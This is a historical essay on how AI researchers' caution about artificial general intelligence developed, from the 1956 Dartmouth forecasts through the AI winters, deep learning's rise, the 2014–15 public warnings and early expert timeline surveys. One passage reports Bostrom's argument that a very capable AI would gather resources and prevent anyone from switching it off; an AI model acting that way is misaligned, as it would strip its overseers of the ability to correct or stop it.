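# Researchers' caution about artificial general intelligence since the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, and how it has changed

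## 1956–2011: how researchers learned not to talk about human-level machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over which tasks count and how close the match must be, so a forecast of AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading the digits on a cheque, and cannot apply its skill to others. Everything AI researchers had built by 2011 was narrow. In 2012 deep learning, which means training neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, began to succeed at one task after another, and it has dominated the field since. Journalists and some entrepreneurs then talked freely about human-level machines, but most researchers still avoided the subject. They had picked up the habit over the previous half-century, especially during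 the AI winters, when funding for AI research and interest in it fell sharply after results disappointed expectations.

"Caution" about AGI can mean three things. Reticence is avoiding the subject or refusing to give dates, whatever one privately believes. Software engineers who stopped calling their work AI in the 1990s because they feared ridicule were reticent, though some of them may have been hopeful. Scepticism is the belief that AGI is far off or that current methods will not reach it. Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, was openly sceptical and set out in *Skeptic* magazine why human-level AI was harder than anyone had anticipated. Precaution is the wish to slow or guard development because powerful AI may come soon and be dangerous. Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, was an early example. In 1997 he wrote about machines that rival the human brain as a matter of international security.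 Someone who is sure that AGI is centuries away has little reason for precaution but may still be reticent.

### What the founders promised

The field's founders were not cautious in any of these ways. John McCarthy, a young professor at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for a workshop there in the summer of 1956. As IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts, he wanted to explore the hypothesis that any feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Early programs played checkers, proved geometry theorems and solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), and the researchers who wrote them extrapolated from these successes.

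On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech, prepared with Allen Newell, to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the speech. The speech also made a much larger claim, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

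Simon went further in 1960, promising machines that could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years" (quoted by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM*). Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach interviewed Minsky for *Life* magazine and quoted him as predicting, "in from three to eight years", a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", one that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him.

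Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy were four of the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and they founded the three leading American AI labs. The most extravagant forecasts of the period came from the people best placed to know, which is part of why their successors became so wary of making forecasts.

### The first winter, and whether there was one

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and ARPA did not ask for specific results. The labs had almost nothing to sell, and Haigh concludes that the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was imminent.

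Machine translation lost its American funding first, after ALPAC, a scientific panel backed by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, judged it in 1966 to be slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Congress then barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct bearing on military needs; Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* dates this to 1969, Haigh to 1973. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a $3-million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. It had expected a system that would take spoken commands from a pilot, but the one it got understood English only if the words came in a particular order.

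In Britain the blow came from a single report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1972). The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion, and he set out to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months with its literature. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains that he approved of work on factory automation and of computing that helped psychology and neurology, but was dismissive of "pure" AI research, the attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. His technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches through possible moves, the number of possibilities multiplies with every added step, so a method that solves a toy problem can be far too slow for a real one. McCarthy replied that AI researchers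 had known this from the beginning. The council published the survey in 1973 with comments by Sutherland, Michie and others, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities until a new government programme, Alvey, revived it in 1983.

The usual explanation for this is that researchers promised too much and their sponsors lost patience. The recollections of the roboticist Hans Moravec support it. He described colleagues caught in a "web of increasing exaggeration". After failing to deliver what they had promised DARPA in one proposal, they felt they couldn't promise less in the next, so they promised more. He said some DARPA staff wanted to teach them a lesson.

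Historians have found other causes for the funding cuts besides the broken promises. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that the research council steered Lighthill's apparently independent report from the outset, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress acted out of a Vietnam-era worry that the military had too much power over universities, which had little to do with whether AI worked. Ron Ohlander of DARPA explained the end of the speech programme in a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He said that, from what colleagues had told him, newer projects had wanted the money and most of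 the agency's AI programme had stayed intact.

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. SIGART, the AI section of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years, it had 3,500. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest, not grants, so these figures do not disprove the cuts. But they do suggest that the cuts fell hardest on a few famous labs, whose researchers later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. That would explain why the whole field drew a lesson from a fairly local loss of money.

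### The 1984 warning and the second winter

Large-scale funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules distilled from interviews with human specialists. A prominent example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a "Fifth Generation" computing project, which American researchers presented as an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA launched a Strategic Computing Initiative, whose test cases included a self-driving military vehicle.

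At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel on the "dark ages" by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case, within five years the autonomous vehicles fail to roll, the Japanese project goes nowhere, every startup collapses, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but to make sure it did not happen he recommended "disciplining ourselves and educating the public", an early call for reticence as a policy.

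Later histories credit Roger Schank, also of Yale, and someone named McDermott with forecasting a chain reaction in four steps. Researchers become pessimistic about their own field, and the press, which has to take its cue from them, follows. Funders who read the press then make severe cuts, and serious research ends for lack of money for machines and students. On this account, doubt among researchers is itself dangerous because it leads to the cuts that end their work.

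The chain is not in the printed transcript, and the panellists disputed parts of it. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared instead that large companies' new AI groups, staffed by people who had barely studied the subject, would disappoint, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, who would listen. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. He went through the false hopes a customer might have about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how rarely the finished product made mistakes. In each case he expected the customer to become better informed and keep buying. Ohlander expected a shakeout among the companies and steady or rising government support.

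Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario came closest to what happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became a cheaper way to run the same software. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year and later moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical machines. Haigh, who recounts these events in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), also cites the budget cuts of the Reagan years, which had nothing to do with AI, as a cause. Customers also found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few companies could afford.

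Haigh compares this with the history of relational databases, which also began with bold, disputed ideas and moved from research labs to startups. Database companies thrived, including the one that became Oracle. If hype alone caused winters, databases should have had one. Expert systems failed because most buyers could not keep them working. Of the mechanisms proposed in 1984, Schank's, in which disappointed businesses bring on the winter, fits this failure better than the famous chain does.

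The damage to research was uneven. Grants became harder to win, which hurt graduate students and postdocs most. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. Yet in *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Researchers continued their work but described it differently.

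### Work under other names

The renaming had begun before the crash. At the 1984 panel, a man from a Fortune 50 company told Schank that his own four-person group had already replaced "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'", which he called expectation management. In the 1990s, companies sold much the same rule-based software under the name "business logic". Popular Science, citing a University of Washington history of computing, reports that researchers disguised their programmes to keep their funding, using euphemisms such as "informatics" and "machine learning".

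Some research went by names other than AI without any intent to disguise it. Pattern recognition and machine learning had their own research community from the 1950s, much of it in engineering schools, and IBM never considered its successful statistical work on speech to be AI. Neural network research was separate for a different reason. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how little a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could do, and the AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed the whole approach. When Geoffrey Hinton and a small number of others revived it, they worked largely outside the elite AI labs. Hinton's name for it, deep learning, refers to the networks' many intermediate layers, not to intelligence.

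Researchers' stated goals shrank as well. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", complained Rodney Brooks, the robot builder who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997; he saw a retreat into specialised subproblems. Schank had already told the panel in 1984 that his colleagues' expectations were too low, because they had forgotten they were there to do science and were nowhere near a solution. HPCwire's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* (2009), about a group at MIT that wanted to start over, reported that by the end of 2009 many researchers felt the field had traded hugely ambitious goals for modest accomplishments. In MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker blamed a rush since the 1980s to get software to market whether or not it embodied any interesting principle of intelligence.

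The best-known description of the mood is John Markoff's *New York Times* report of October 2005, written after five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race. Markoff presented the race as the re-emergence of a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered". At the low point, he wrote, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term artificial intelligence for fear that others would see them as wild-eyed dreamers. This is reticence in the strict sense, because it concerns what people were willing to say to others and leaves open what they believed. McCarthy, by then an emeritus professor at Stanford, told the paper that the interest of journalists and investors had "fluctuated wildly" while the research had "continued all along".

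Entrepreneurs talked more freely about human-level AI. In March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to reach it through neuroscience. Google's founders also spoke so enthusiastically about the future of AI that they started rumours that the company was secretly building a general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hoped to build one himself, visited Google and talked with its research staff, including its research director, Peter Norvig. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) understood why the rumours had started but doubted that they were true.

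### A name for the old goal

Goertzel had also helped to give the abandoned ambition a new name, as he recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implied that other AI research was not about real AI. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but liked the other suggestions less. He learned later that Gubrud had used the same words in his 1997 article.

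The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to people who had built, for example, a very strong chess computer. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a separate thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. One advantage of "general" was that it recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded that "general" was awkward too, because no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Many later disputes over whether AGI is near stem from these two problems.

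The name made the goal easier to discuss among people who already shared it, but at first it had little effect elsewhere. Legg told the journalist Cade Metz that around 2007 anyone who raised the subject of general AI was generally considered eccentric at best and deluded and unscientific at worst, according to the *Forbes* article *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024). By August 2011 Goertzel thought the term was "catching on reasonably well" among scientists as well as in the futurist media. But he was its chief promoter, and his group by then had its own conference series, so he may have been hearing mostly from supporters. Legg had co-founded a London company, DeepMind, in 2010 to pursue the goal commercially.

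## 2012–2015: deep learning succeeds, and researchers and the press describe it differently

When Legg and his partners founded DeepMind, most specialists in computer vision saw little value in neural networks. They thought programmers had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that it used one and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In 2012 the three, then at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the field's main contest and won by a wide margin.

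### What AlexNet did

The contest used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled by hand. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then tested them on new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it was counted as an error if none of them was right. The Toronto entry, which became known as AlexNet after Krizhevsky's first name, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

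AlexNet takes the raw colour values of an image's pixels and passes them through eight layers containing about 60 million adjustable weights. The first five layers slide small filters across the image so that they can detect a pattern wherever it appears. The last three combine the results into a probability for each category. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the correct label and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers had known how to do this since the 1980s but had struggled to make it work in networks with many layers. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, they had lacked labelled data and computing power. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards.

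The result was hard to dismiss because every entrant had the same training photographs and the organisers kept the test labels to themselves. Depth also seemed to matter, because the results got worse when the Toronto group removed any one of the five filter layers, although each held no more than 1% of the weights. The group expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets". This was an early bet on scaling, which means improving a model with more parameters, data and computing power rather than a new idea. Within two years, nearly all the leading entrants were using networks of this kind.

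Vision researchers changed their minds about a method. AlexNet only labeled photographs, so it was as narrow as any system before it. It bore on AGI only indirectly, by showing that a general learning procedure could beat knowledge that experts had put in by hand. In November 2012, after *The New York Times* had reported on the excitement over deep learning, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected in the *New Yorker* to any larger conclusion. He wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, which would not necessarily get anyone to the moon.

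### One program, many games

DeepMind produced the first prominent deep-learning result that its makers presented as a step towards generality. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s, and in February 2015 they reported results on 49 games in *Nature*. The program's only inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow each possible joystick move. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally made a random one to explore. It then adjusted the network to bring its earlier estimate closer to the points it had just won plus its new estimate of the points still to come.

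The program reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game and gave the program no rules. But it trained a separate network for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play, and a network that had mastered one game could not play another. The program also scored roughly nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things in the right order before earning any points. The learning procedure was fairly general but each trained network was narrow, so whether someone called this progress towards AGI depended on which of these they had in mind.

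DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had no doubt that it was progress, and they spoke of AGI when few other researchers would. The BBC's *Researchers*, a look back at the 2010s, quotes the mission statement on the company's website in 2014: "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else." Google bought the company that year for around £400 million. The founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

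### Researchers play down their own success

In February 2015 LeCun, whose methods were succeeding and who now headed Facebook's AI laboratory, told *IEEE Spectrum* that his least favourite description of deep learning was that it works just like the brain. He said that deep learning takes some inspiration from biology but is very far from what the brain does, and that the comparison gives it an aura of magic. He thought this was dangerous because it leads to hype, and he repeated a lesson from the 1980s, that the field had gone through AI winters after people claimed things they could not deliver.

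In October 2014 the same interviewer had spoken to Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected figures in machine learning. In Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Jordan calls deep learning "largely a rebranding of neural networks" and the idea that it draws on an understanding of the brain "patently false". A so-called neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple curve. Statisticians had used the same mathematics since the 1950s, calling it logistic regression. The training algorithm also sends a signal backwards through the layers, which Jordan thought the brain pretty clearly does not do.

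Jordan was just as careful about what the networks had achieved. They could identify an object in a picture, but they could not handle a cluttered scene or predict what would happen if someone sat on the object or put something on top of it. He thought talk of a revolution was "overwrought". When Gomes asked whether a billion dollars would be enough to build machines that think like people, Jordan answered that researchers choose a smaller problem on which they can make progress. His own group, for example, had worked on answering questions about geography. He said that he never met believers in the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will at some point improve itself beyond human control or comprehension. He thought it was partly philosophy and partly literature, and that it gave him no ideas for algorithms.

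Jordan's answers show two kinds of caution. On vision, he was sceptical about what systems could do in 2014 and gave reasons that anyone could check. On the singularity, he was closer to reticent, and mostly explained why the subject was not part of his work. He gave no date for human-level machines and did not argue that they were impossible. His one firm forecast was about data analysis. He said that if the hype continued, a "big-data winter" would follow and people would call the whole thing a failure within two to five years, but no such collapse came.

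Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning group and was by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the period. At a conference in California in March 2015, he said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might come in the far future, but that no one could usefully work on the problem yet. His argument against precaution rested on scepticism about how soon such machines could arrive.

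Ng was nevertheless interested in AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a later letter to readers of his newsletter, he calls building it one of the grandest challenges of our time and recalls co-organising a workshop on human-level AI nearly 17 years earlier at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. He writes that even a 1% chance of building AGI could make a business very valuable, which tempted entrepreneurs to found companies on that argument. The resulting hype made many respectable scientists "shy away from talking about it". He compares AGI to cold fusion, where repeated false hopes of cheap energy meant that even responsible scientists risked their reputations by mentioning the subject.

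Ng was describing other people's motives, some time after the fact. But by his account, the AI winters were not the only reason researchers fell silent; they were also reacting to the enthusiasm of others at the time. LeCun gave a similar explanation in 2018, which the sociologist Vassilis Galanos reprints in his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). LeCun wrote that serious scientists avoided futuristic predictions to preserve their credibility, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

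Hinton, one of the most important deep-learning researchers, thought AGI was distant and dangerous, but continued his research. A *New Yorker* article of November 2015 reported that he expected human-level machines no sooner than 2070, and that he was not hopeful about them because he thought political systems would use them to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on, he replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

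### Warnings from outside the field

The entrepreneurs and celebrities who took up the subject in 2014 mostly did so to raise the alarm. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in a 2014 interview quoted by Galanos that he had invested in DeepMind not for the return but to "keep an eye on what's going on", because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome". That August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that its developers were "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs first and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades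 later, and he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

Much of this drew on *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any goal, however trivial, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Even well-meaning builders would have to specify the right goal, or find another way to control the machine, before it became too capable to correct. This argument applies even if AGI is far off, provided it is possible.

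That is why the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments. Ng's point about Mars concerned timing, and it defeats the case for working on the problem now only if solving it will take less time than building the machines. Gates, who also put the danger decades away, thought that was soon enough to worry. None of the three public figures had first-hand knowledge of the latest research, and Musk's language in particular suggested an urgency that he did little to justify. But expertise in training image classifiers does not obviously qualify anyone to judge how long it will take to make a very capable machine safe.

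### Researchers who raised the subject themselves

Hawking wrote his first warning, an article in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the article. The four argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just tell it to call on landing and do nothing else.

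Russell developed the argument in a November 2014 essay for the online magazine *Edge*. He argued that a system optimising an objective will often push everything the objective leaves out to an extreme if that helps even slightly, and people may care a great deal about one of those things. The result is like the old story of the genie who grants exactly what was asked for. Russell also answered colleagues who said that AGI was too far off to discuss. He pointed out that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about a breakthrough in their own field, but not that they usually are. The AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were wrong because they were too optimistic.

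The most visible sign that others in the field shared such views was an open letter published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation co-founded by Tegmark. Russell, Hassabis, Legg, Hinton and LeCun signed it, as did Musk and Hawking. The signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and added that such systems "must do what we want them to do". They gave no date for AGI and did not mention human extinction. An accompanying list of research topics ranged from employment and law to the long-term control of very capable systems. The letter is good evidence that safety had become a respectable research topic, but it is poor evidence of what the signatories believed about timelines, since someone who thought AGI was centuries away could also have signed it.

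Musk, the investor Sam Altman, AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, which they announced on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Galanos describes the plan as a laboratory free of corporate pressure that would give its research away so that anyone could compete with Google and Facebook. The founders wrote that human-level AI could benefit or damage society to a degree hard to imagine, but that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when it might come within reach.

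Altman said in a 2023 podcast interview that people had thought OpenAI's founders insane for saying they would work on AGI. He remembered an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory privately messaging reporters to say that the new group was not very good and that talk of AGI was ridiculous. Altman did not name the scientist, and by 2023 the story reflected well on him. But his account fits what Legg had said about attitudes in 2007, and it suggests that at the end of 2015 openly pursuing AGI could still hurt a researcher's reputation somewhat.

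### What reached the newspapers

The general press changed the balance of these views. Hawking, Tegmark, Wilczek and Russell wrote the May 2014 article, but the headline named only Hawking and left out Russell, the one AI researcher among them. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had set the media "buzzing" with the idea that AI might threaten humanity. The technology site CNET reported the mild open letter of January 2015 under a headline about protecting mankind from machines. A newspaper did collect academics' opinions that spring, but DaveS7's post on the news site Slashdot, *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, introduced them with the warnings of Musk, Gates and Hawking.

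The press also misreported sceptics, including Jordan. The article on his interview opened by attributing to him the opinion that computer vision was "no further along" than physics had been when Isaac Newton sat under his apple tree. In the interview, he had said that calling vision solved was like saying that physicists understood everything once the apple fell. They had understood something about forces, he added, and "that was important". Another Slashdot post, *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data* (agent elevator, 2014), then repeated the magazine's wording as what Jordan was "basically saying". Jordan replied on his laboratory's blog on 22 October. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), sent to a university mailing list the next day, quoted him as saying that he did not think big data "a delusion at all". He thought it was transforming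 academia and society. Bob (2014), writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compared the episode with Gelman's own recent reply to an article in *The New York Times*, "No, I didn't say that".

The magazine had not invented everything, since Jordan did compare careless data analysis to building bridges without any science and say that the designers of brain-like chips were relying on faith. He also accepted some of the blame, answering "Yes, it's a partnership" when Gomes protested that academics are often desperate for journalists to write about them.

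Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure what coverage was like in general, which anecdotes like these cannot show. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from the more than three million articles *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016. Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI, and marked which of a list of specific hopes and concerns it mentioned.

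Press coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, three years before AlexNet. The deep-learning boom therefore amplified a rise that had already started. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worries about jobs also rose sharply. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. It picked up slightly in the last few years of the period, though many of those recent articles were about earlier disappointments.

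The figures for particular fears are less reliable than those for coverage as a whole. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and they counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on one concern, military uses, and about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed these errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. False positives alone would not produce a rising trend, and the two researchers found a similar rise when they ran an automatic classifier over Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The study does contradict the common complaint that the press presented AI mainly as a menace. It cannot show whether journalists distorted what researchers thought, because the workers did not record who was speaking in each paragraph.

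*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of public warnings between 2014 and 2018 and traces their effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they had undeniable standing in their own fields but extended it to a subject where their knowledge was questionable. He found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking. A chronology can show that a warning came before a policy document and that officials cited it, but not that they would have written something else without it. Galanos's thesis also notes that Russell, an AI specialist, supported Hawking's statements, so the debate did not divide neatly into alarmed outsiders and calm specialists.

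The specialists had also chosen, at least in part, to stay away. For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They told him that hype could harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than the research could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding.

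## 2012–2019: the first surveys of when researchers expected human-level AI

The specialists whom Galanos interviewed had reasons for saying little about AGI, but those reasons don't show when they expected it to arrive. A confidential survey partly avoids this problem, because experts can answer anonymously without risking a grant or their reputation. Between 2012 and 2019, six teams asked experts for their timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A timeline is usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have been reached.

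Earlier polls had been small or informal. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report previously unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after McCarthy's workshop there. The audience, which included many prominent researchers, voted on how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

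### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom, who was then writing *Superintelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "AGI", "singularity" and "human-level" because they thought these terms would annoy some people or tie the questionnaire to one camp. Later teams kept the name HLMI but changed the definition. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

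| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
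| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall figure of 2040. They were the most likely to reply and had chosen to work on the goal. But the other three groups gave dates only eight to ten years later. Seven of the 170 people said HLMI would never become 50% likely, and 28 said it would never become 90% likely. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which makes the dates slightly too early. Even so, a far smaller share answered "never" than at Dartmouth. The lower bar probably explains much of the difference, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

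### Surveys of conference authors and attendees

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has since repeated. In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They offered payment and did not mention the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on AGI would be no more likely than others to open it. About a fifth replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine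 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the answers. The respondents published at the same conferences and presumably read the same papers, so the 44-year gap suggests that something besides technical knowledge shaped their forecasts.

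Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed too many enthusiasts. In early 2017 he used their definition of HLMI to survey authors from two broad AI conferences and robotics specialists. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the roboticists. Walsh gives no response rate for either group, and he kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least 100 replies.

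Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, who had followed a link from an article about a poker-playing program. Their median forecast for HLMI was 2039, more than two decades earlier than the researchers'. The readers were volunteers, mostly young and well educated, and not a representative sample of the public. But no other survey of these years compares researchers with interested outsiders on the same question. Walsh concluded that public expectations needed to be dampened, and noted that AI winters had followed when progress fell short of expectations.

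Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked what share of the tasks that people are paid to do machines could perform, instead of asking about HLMI. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at ICML, at a general AI conference in Stockholm and at a conference in Prague on human-level AI. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 40% that leaves out everyone who declined on the spot. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and gave them a 50% chance of being able to do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% thus doubled the forecast time, which helps to explain why small differences in a definition of AGI can matter so much.

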